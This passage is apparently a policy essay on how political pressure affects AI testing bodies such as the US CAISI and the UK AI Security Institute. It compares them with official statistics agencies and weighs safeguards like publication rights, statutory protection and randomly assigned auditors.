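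The officials' reason was that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This is a serious argument, because an attacker can learn from a public report which model writes working exploits (programs that use a software flaw) and which model's safeguards are easiest to get past. Developers often send CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers see more of what a model can do than the public does. The government can always publish a withheld report later, but nobody can withdraw a finding once it is public.

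The argument justifies withholding details better than it justifies a general halt. CAISI could publish a score without the method behind it, or wait to publish until the developer had fixed the fault. Secrecy also caused a problem that same month. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the department had cited an undisclosed security concern that was later described as a narrow jailbreak. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision.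 Without a published evaluation, outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified the order.

### What CAISI published after June

The halt was incomplete. CAISI released two evaluations in July, both of Chinese models.

| Released | Model | Capabilities | Security or safeguards | Narrative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
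| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | No | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute | Cyber only | Cyber only | No |

The institute and CAISI updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August. In late November, CAISI's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. The Associated Press reported that month that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The claim was therefore right about the autumn but not about the whole period since June.

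The July reports fit the security argument poorly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) discloses that the model, which anyone can download, never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks and answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. It also gives exploit scores for American models, including 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An attacker choosing a model would find all of these results useful. Both reports omit how often the model repeats the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen Square, which would be of no use to an attacker.

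The June order can't be the original reason for the gap, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report had already left out the narrative score a month earlier. CAISI may have stopped running the test, or may have run it and kept the results, but nobody has shown which. The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", which allows officials to publish nothing.

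### Objections from both parties

Two members of Congress challenged the halt directly. The first was Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who sent a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, signed by him alone (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure critical systems, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's findings help private testers build better benchmarks and help American companies learn about weaknesses in Chinese models.

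Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why officials had removed CAISI's leaders, deleted the page and blocked its reports, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He asked for answers by 1 September.

Budd's letter is more telling than Khanna's because he was criticising his own party's administration. Khanna overstates one point when he writes that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Fall left in July after three months. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department confirmed the departure without explaining it, and that Axios's sources said he had resigned. He may have been forced out, but the evidence is much weaker than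 it is for Burns. Budd and Khanna both defend CAISI largely because its reports expose Chinese models. Neither is as urgent in asking it to publish its findings on American models, although American readers use those more.

### Closer to the president

In September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By 30 September, NIST had also relabelled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017. The order applied to every agency, so the new name is little evidence of how independent CAISI is.

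On 12 October The Information reported that the administration intended to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes two former officials as saying that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account establishes how many people have moved, or whether anyone at the White House now sees results before CAISI's acting head does.

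Supporters of the arrangement think that being near the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The events of June lend some support to this view. CAISI had the technical knowledge about Mythos and Fable, but people the president listens to made the decision, and they might have made a better one if they had consulted a tester daily. Critics fear that the White House could mute or alter findings to please the technology industry. Both could happen, because a tester can gain influence over a decision while losing the freedom to publish the evidence for it. Intelligence agencies are in roughly this position. That may suit a classified study of cyberweapons, but it is a poor arrangement for reports that companies and the public are supposed to trust.

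### How far behind was DeepSeek V4?

CAISI's most disputed published figure is its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of about two months. CAISI found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

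*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, which allows comparisons between models that took somewhat different tests. CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success would be 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance.

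To convert points into months, CAISI plots the scores of each country's best models against their release dates and draws a line through each set. For example, if the American line rises by 50 points a month, a model 400 points below it is eight months behind.

The strongest objection concerns the mix of tests. V4 came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine. Nearly all of its lag comes from the other three, for which DeepSeek had reported no results.

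| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

CAISI weights five subjects equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one of the nine tests. Counting only those nine, the three tests in the table carry half the total weight, compared with a third in a simple average.

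CAISI has good answers to part of this criticism. Several of the other six tests are too easy to distinguish between current models. On one mathematics test, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. DeepSeek had its own interest in reporting tests on which it did well, whereas CAISI fixed its list before it saw the results. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, is secret, so developers can't train models on it and outsiders can't check it. However, the abstract puzzles show much the same gap, and a private organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote those.

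Critics on programmers' forums made a different complaint about later tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and it also applies to the tests of V4. Testers stop a model after a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), and some Chinese models need more tokens to reach an answer. CAISI allowed every model a weighted total of one million tokens on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. A limit in dollars would also be equal for every model and might favour V4, because CAISI found that V4 cost less than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

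CAISI's next report shows how much the mix of tests can matter. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight tests given to both models, and seven points ahead on the eighth, the hacking puzzles. Yet CAISI matched V4 with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December. Between the two reports, CAISI dropped the abstract puzzles and added a test of exploit-writing. GLM-5.2's better hacking score explains some of the difference, but the change of tests probably explains a good deal of it. CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, covers only chance variation on the chosen tasks. At 50 points a month, that is about half a month, which makes the estimate of "eight months" look far more exact than it is.

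Most of this could be settled with little effort. CAISI could recalculate the lag leaving out each test in turn, and rerun V4 with larger token limits to see whether its scores keep rising. Outside testers could promise to keep PortBench secret and run it on the same downloaded copy of V4. In May CAISI promised fuller accounts of PortBench and the lag calculation, but its July report contains only short descriptions of both. Britain's institute, using its own tasks, found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had narrowed during 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. This second measurement is useful, but it covers only hacking and compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones.

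I would not read bias into the eight months, and neither the choice of tests nor the weights need a political explanation.

### An office without a statute

No law created CAISI or defines its duties, so an administration can rename, move or abolish it without asking Congress. CAISI's head has no fixed term. Companies submit models voluntarily, and neither they nor other agencies have to act on what CAISI finds. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A loan from a government technology fund brings the year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer.

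The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, in the same month as the halt. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, since the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote business.

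The committee vote is the last recorded step. The bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Even if the bill passes, it will protect only what it mentions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has existed in law for more than a century, and its commissioner has a four-year term, but Trump still dismissed McEntarfer in an afternoon. A law that authorised CAISI's budget without protecting its head or requiring it to publish would make the office harder to abolish, but an administration could still dismiss its head or withhold its findings.

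### Control of the office and control of the findings

The reversal test gives different results for different interventions. Burns's removal does badly if Transformer's account is right, because a researcher from a company the president liked would presumably have kept the job. The deleted page can't be judged without knowing why it was deleted. The evidence on the publication halt is mixed. If officials had wanted to release only results that made American AI look good, they would have kept the narrative score, on which American models did well, and might have cut the finding that V4 was cheap for its ability. But both evaluations released despite the halt reported that a Chinese model trailed the American frontier. A pre-release test in which an American model did badly would be a useful comparison, but CAISI has published no such result since June, and outsiders don't know whether it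 has one.

The evidence that the administration controls CAISI's staff is strong. The evidence that it controls publication is nearly as strong, although it rests on unnamed sources and on the administration's failure to deny the report when asked. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. No employee has alleged it, no leaked draft differs from a published report, and the critics quoted in November were describing what they feared might happen.

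This absence is only mildly reassuring, because most of the 40 or more evaluations are secret and a changed score in one of them would leave no public trace. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 report on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The text gives the developer's market value as of the 17th, so someone was still editing it that day. That update is harmless, but a congressional committee that obtained the 8 July version could see whether anything else had changed.

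## Which protections have held, and which AI testing has

A protection can preserve a statistic without protecting the person who produced it. Greece's corrected deficit figure stood even though a court convicted Andreas Georgiou over how he published it, and the American jobs figures seem to have stayed free of manipulation after President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer. The table compares the main protections with the cases. A protection counts as failed if it existed in some form but did not stop the interference.

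| Protection | Where it held | Where it failed | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, dismissal only for cause | No clear case | US jobs figures, 2025 (term only) | None for CAISI's head |
| Release dates set in advance | US jobs figures since the dismissal | China's youth unemployment, 2023 | None at CAISI |
| Right to publish | CDC's weekly report, 2020 | CDC's weekly report, 2025 | METR's terms at Anthropic |
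| Second producer of the figure | Online prices in Argentina | Argentina's provincial indexes | Retests of open-weight models |
| Foreign or international check | Greece's deficit | Argentina, for six years | UK AI Security Institute |
| Courts | Deleted US health web pages | Georgiou's prosecution | Anthropic's lawsuits |
| Self-governing academy | Soviet Academy of Sciences, 1964 | Soviet agricultural academy, 1948 | Universities and non-profit testers |
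| Written integrity policy | Partly, by scientists' own accounts | CDC, 2020 and 2025 | Federal policies that cover NIST |
| Users who need the true result | Soviet bomb physics, probably | Soviet farming | Developers fixing security flaws |

How the protections worked or broke down is more informative than a count of successes and failures, because these few well-known cases can't show how reliable each protection is.

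### Secure jobs and courts

A fixed term protects the head of an office who publishes bad news only if the government must prove a cause, such as misconduct, to end the term early. McEntarfer's four-year term had no such condition, so her dismissal doesn't show whether a term with one would have protected her. Congress could give CAISI's head both a term and a cause requirement. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned Trump's dismissal of a member of a regulatory commission. A cause requirement for the head of an office inside the Commerce Department might not survive a court challenge. A fixed term also gives no protection after it ends, and prosecutors can pursue a statistician for years afterwards,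 as they did in Greece.

Courts act only when someone sues, usually after the damage is done. American health agencies agreed to restore deleted web pages only after several lawsuits, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Georgiou's favour more than twelve years after he published the deficit figure. A company punished by the government can sue, as Anthropic has, so far with one ruling for it and one against. But a CAISI employee whose report is never published has no obvious claim, and neither do readers who don't know it exists.

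### Release dates and the right to publish

Release dates set in advance let outsiders see when an agency withholds a figure, though they don't stop it from manipulating the figure. When China withheld its youth unemployment rate and the CDC skipped an issue of its weekly report, everyone who followed those releases knew at once. CAISI has no such calendar, so outsiders could not tell in autumn 2026 whether it was withholding a report or had not written one. Congress could require CAISI to publish either the result or a notice explaining why it is withholding it, a set number of days after testing a model.

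An office with a right to publish can release its work without outside approval. The CDC's journal was independent by custom but had no firm right to publish. In 2020 the custom held because the agency's director told staff to ignore the adviser who wanted to stop publication. In 2025 the health department, which oversees the CDC, ordered the journal to stop publishing, and the custom did not prevent it.

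International principles have protected official statisticians on paper for three decades. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) endorses ten principles that the Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. Agencies are to choose their methods according to "strictly professional considerations", and they may comment publicly when anyone misuses their figures. But professional independence appears only in the preamble, and the text provides no inspection, complaint procedure or penalty. Argentina's government took over the country's price index thirteen years after the commission adopted the principles. The principles still give statisticians a standard to cite when refusing an order.

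It is hard to show statistically that formal independence produces better figures, because countries that grant it usually also have free newspapers, working courts and opposition parties. Martinez's work on night lights gives a reason for caution, since he found that the quality of a country's statistics office did not explain why autocracies report more growth than their lights imply. But this doesn't rule out an effect of independence, because a skilled office can still take orders. A better study would follow countries that changed their statistics laws and check whether the gap between official figures and an outside measure narrowed afterwards.

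### A second measurement

Falsifying a figure is harder when someone with independent funding measures the same thing from beyond the government's reach. Cavallo, at an American university, met both conditions, but the Argentine provinces met neither, and seven of them announced that they would stop publishing.

International bodies can also impose real penalties on a government that publishes false figures, but only if it needs something from them. European law required Greece to submit its accounts to Eurostat, and its creditors were waiting for Eurostat's assessment. Argentina had repaid the IMF in 2006, so it had much less to fear from the fund, which took six years to censure it.

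Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to Cavallo's prices, because outsiders can repeat a government's test on their own copies, which officials can't easily recall. But the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers. Outsiders can therefore check what CAISI publishes about DeepSeek far more easily than anything it might publish about GPT or Claude, even though the American government has the most at stake in American models.

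### Academies and users

The Soviet Academy of Sciences could reject Lysenko's ally in 1964 because its members elected new colleagues by secret ballot. Lysenko's critics had no such protection in the agricultural academy in 1948, when he was its president. American advisory committees resemble the agricultural academy in one respect, since a cabinet secretary can dismiss their members, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did with the CDC's vaccine committee. AI testing has no academy of its own. Universities and non-profit testers choose their own leaders, but companies decide whether these testers can examine an unreleased model.

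Users who need a true result protect it only if an error would soon hurt them. Developers have such a need with security flaws in AI models, because attackers can exploit the flaws that testers miss. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found. Few customers have a comparable need for a chatbot to be right about a massacre or a disputed election, so fewer people have a reason to defend tests of political content.

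### Integrity policies and surveys of scientists

At least 28 American federal bodies have written scientific integrity policies. The policies typically give scientists some freedom to publish and speak, and a way to report interference. The best-known attempt to find out whether they work is a series of surveys by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has campaigned for such policies.

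*Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the 2018 survey. The researchers emailed 63,248 people at 16 agencies and received 4,211 responses (6.7%). At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 83% of respondents agreed that political interests hindered science-based decisions. The figure was 58% at three Interior Department agencies, 48% at the CDC, 42% at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and 32% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

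The next survey, in autumn 2022 under President Biden, went to 46,616 scientists at six agencies. Only 1,828 replied, or 3.9%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023). The share of respondents who thought political interests hindered decisions had fallen to 48% at the EPA but had hardly changed at the CDC, where it was 44%. One form of interference seems not to have declined overall.

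| Agency | Told to omit politically contentious words, 2018 | Same question, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 30% | 36% |
| EPA | 37% | 31% |
| FDA | 14% | 25% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| NOAA | 16% | 21% |
| Department of Agriculture | 23% | 15% |

The rate rose at three agencies and fell at three, and the simple average rose from 24.8% to 25.5%. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the two years similar, which is fair for the average but not for the FDA, where the rate rose 11 percentage points. If the roughly 300 FDA answers each year were random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

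These samples were not random, however. In 2022, 456 scientists reported being told to omit words, which was 26% of those who answered the question but only 1% of everyone who received the survey. People with a grievance may have been more eager to reply, or too nervous to do so. Goldman and colleagues say their results are not representative. Comparisons between years are more reliable than the percentages themselves, but only if the same kinds of people replied each time. The sponsor's sympathies are also a problem, since its 2023 report openly favours Biden's record. Its finding that this kind of censorship persisted under Biden is more credible, though, because it goes against the report's main message.

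Differences between agencies suggest that leaders matter a good deal. The EPA and the FDA served the same president in 2018, yet their scientists' answers were 51 points apart, and many FDA respondents praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, for defending their work. The agencies' policies were also worded differently, so leadership may not explain the whole gap. The cause of the improvement at the EPA is also unclear, because Biden both changed the agency's leaders and ordered stronger policies, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

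A policy that relies on complaints also needs people willing to complain. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2018 report *Science Under Trump*, 64% of respondents thought their agency followed its integrity policy, but only 42% would report a violation and trust the agency to treat them fairly. In April 2022, Congress's auditors found that public health agencies, including the CDC, had no procedures that defined political interference or explained how to report and deal with it. Because these policies come from the executive branch, a president can rewrite them, as Trump did in his 2025 order on "gold standard science."

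The same federal policies cover CAISI's staff at NIST. An anonymous survey of government AI testers could show whether anyone has asked them to change a finding, but the office is so small that a detailed answer might reveal who wrote it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A small group of specialists has reason to prioritize the gravest dangers, but the change put the political content of AI answers largely outside the institute's work. The institute is therefore unlikely to provide a second opinion on CAISI's narrative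 score.

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website (note beneath de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). This leaves it more exposed to pressure from ministers than a body with its own governing law. It has no regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

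The AI Security Institute's leaders are close to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This gives the institute influence that CAISI lacked in the dispute over Mythos and Fable, but it also means that one person helps run the tests and advises the politicians affected by the results. Parliament has less access to the institute. In September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had not been confirmed after almost two months.

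The UK AI Security Institute's greatest weakness is that companies choose whether to let it test their models. On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, left the institute out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) presented this as the company's decision. About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

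An American official said the purpose was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The request passes the reversal test reasonably well, because it applied regardless of what the British might find and was for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But it also showed that the US government could suspend the main foreign check on American models without a law or formal order, and for two weeks outsiders had reason to blame only the company.

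The White House then changed its mind. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal and confirmed on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was already evaluating the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan, when asked whether the arrangement would last, replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Greece could not have stopped Eurostat's checks with a request. A treaty or contract guaranteeing the institute's access would bring its protection closer to Eurostat's.

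Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, and share its methods for evaluating models. More testers would make a result harder to suppress, provided they had access to the model. But if they all depended on Washington's permission, a single request could still stop all of them from testing.

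### Joint tests and secret questions

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their joint report of July 2026 covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3. A joint report makes it harder for either government to change the findings quietly, because the other has a copy. It is less useful as a check on accuracy, because the institutes agree on one set of findings instead of producing two independent ones. They would learn more by testing the same model separately, exchanging sealed results and then publishing both. Even this would be a weak check on claims about Chinese models, because both governments regard China as a rival.

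In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes the tests as standardised and independent, using "blind" datasets. As with CAISI's PortBench, secrecy stops developers from training on the questions but also stops outsiders from checking them.

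NIST could reduce this problem with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters even one character of it. NIST would publish the hash of the questions and answer key before testing began, then release the file once it had retired the questions. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the test after seeing the scores. The hash can't show that the original questions were fair, but outsiders could judge that once the file was released, which would give officials a reason to write the test carefully.

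### Evaluators inside companies

Private evaluators don't answer to a minister, but they need a company's permission for access to its models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

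METR's position is weaker than that of bank examiners, because a bank can't send its examiners away. METR is still independent, however. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore see that METR's conclusion contradicts the company's, but they can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

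OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four assessors are safer than one, since the company would have to disappoint or persuade all of them. But the agreed scope matters as much as the right to publish, because an assessor who may study only cyberattacks can't report that a model has begun to avoid questions about the president.

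METR works with both companies, so it can compare them and would still have some access if it lost one as a client. But this also makes one small organisation the source of much of what the public learns from inside two leading developers. A government that wanted to discourage such reports could pressure METR or the companies that give it access.

### Audit laws and a clearinghouse

A law can require a company to accept audits that would otherwise need its permission. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly deadline makes a missing audit easy to notice, just as a scheduled release date does for missing statistics. But the law can't protect tests before 2028, and Congress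 could override it.

An audit duty also leaves open who picks the auditor. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has collected public comments on this, and its *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) records worries that companies would capture the auditors they hired and that too few people were qualified to do the work. Suppose two of ten auditors are lenient. A developer that can choose freely will hire one of those two every time, and the other eight will learn that being strict loses them business. If someone else assigns auditors at random, the developer gets a lenient one only 20% of the time, and leniency no longer brings in business.

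*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, random assignment may not explain the whole effect. Rechecking would also be harder for AI auditors, because nobody can measure a model's honesty as directly as the smoke from a chimney.

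The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors who meet minimum standards, collect fees from companies that choose to join, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would not choose or directly pay their auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal protects better against companies than against the government. The Federation warns that partisan influence over federal agencies is growing, but it would let a body under direct government oversight decide who may audit. An administration that disliked a finding could withdraw the auditor's accreditation or send it no more work. The draft Great American AI Act carries the same risk. Transformer reports that the Act would have CAISI license auditing organisations and require frontier companies to use one, though the companies would not have to follow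 the auditor's advice. The Federation's proposal also relies on voluntary fees, so a developer that expects a bad audit can decline to join.

It would help if the law required auditors to be assigned at random by a published procedure, so that officials couldn't steer a difficult case to a friendly auditor. The law could also let an auditor lose accreditation only for stated faults, with an appeal to a court. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* suggests borrowing from company accounting, where private bodies lead in writing the standards and public regulators oversee them. As another source of money, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would take advice from industry and civil society and set rules on who qualifies as an assessor. Such a fund would be further from the government, but it couldn't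 force a company to give assessors access.

### Results too dangerous to publish

Some findings could help an attacker, and officials have cited this risk to justify CAISI's silence. The usual reply is to publish the verdict and withhold the methods. A testing office could announce which version of a model it tested and in what month, whether the model crossed a stated danger threshold, and whether the developer fixed the problem. It would keep the prompts, the biological details and the working exploits secret.

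This reply works for most results, but not when an attacker could learn from the verdict alone which model to try. A short delay solves this when the developer can repair the model, but nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The office then has to weigh helping attackers against warning everyone else, and staying silent for a while may sometimes be right.

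When a tester publishes only a verdict, the public also has to take it on trust, which is hardest when politicians may have interfered. Someone outside the chain of command therefore needs to see the full evidence and have the right to say publicly whether the verdict matches it. This could be a congressional committee, an inspector general or a partner institute abroad. Visible redactions also help. Readers of METR's report know that Anthropic removed something, whereas an unpublished report has no visible gaps for them to ask about. The argument that full publication is dangerous does not apply to tests of political slant or censorship, which an office can publish in full once it has retired the questions.

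### Escaping the state and depending on firms

A tester who avoids government money may need a company's goodwill instead. Even without threats, an evaluator who embarrasses a developer may get a later version of the next model, a narrower scope or fewer days to test it. Governments can become dependent in the same way. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits may well be good value for the public, but they give ministers a reason to stay on friendly terms with two companies that another part of the government tests.

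The record so far is better than the objection implies. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic within weeks of gaining its new access, and the British institute has reported flaws in both companies' models. But these results are early, and both developers wanted a reputation for openness at the time. A harder test will come when an evaluator's finding would delay a profitable release.

Depending on a company carries different risks from depending on the state. A developer can deny a tester access but can't prosecute it, and the tester can take its skills to a competitor. A government can dismiss its own testers and frighten private ones, but it could also force a company to give testers access. An evaluator with legally required access, several sources of money and staff from outside government is therefore harder to control than one that depends on a single patron.

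That mix of patrons protects testers less when the patrons want the same answer. American officials and developers may both want a domestic model to beat a Chinese one, so neither would have much reason to defend a tester who found that it didn't. A foreign institute might defend the tester if it still had access to the model.
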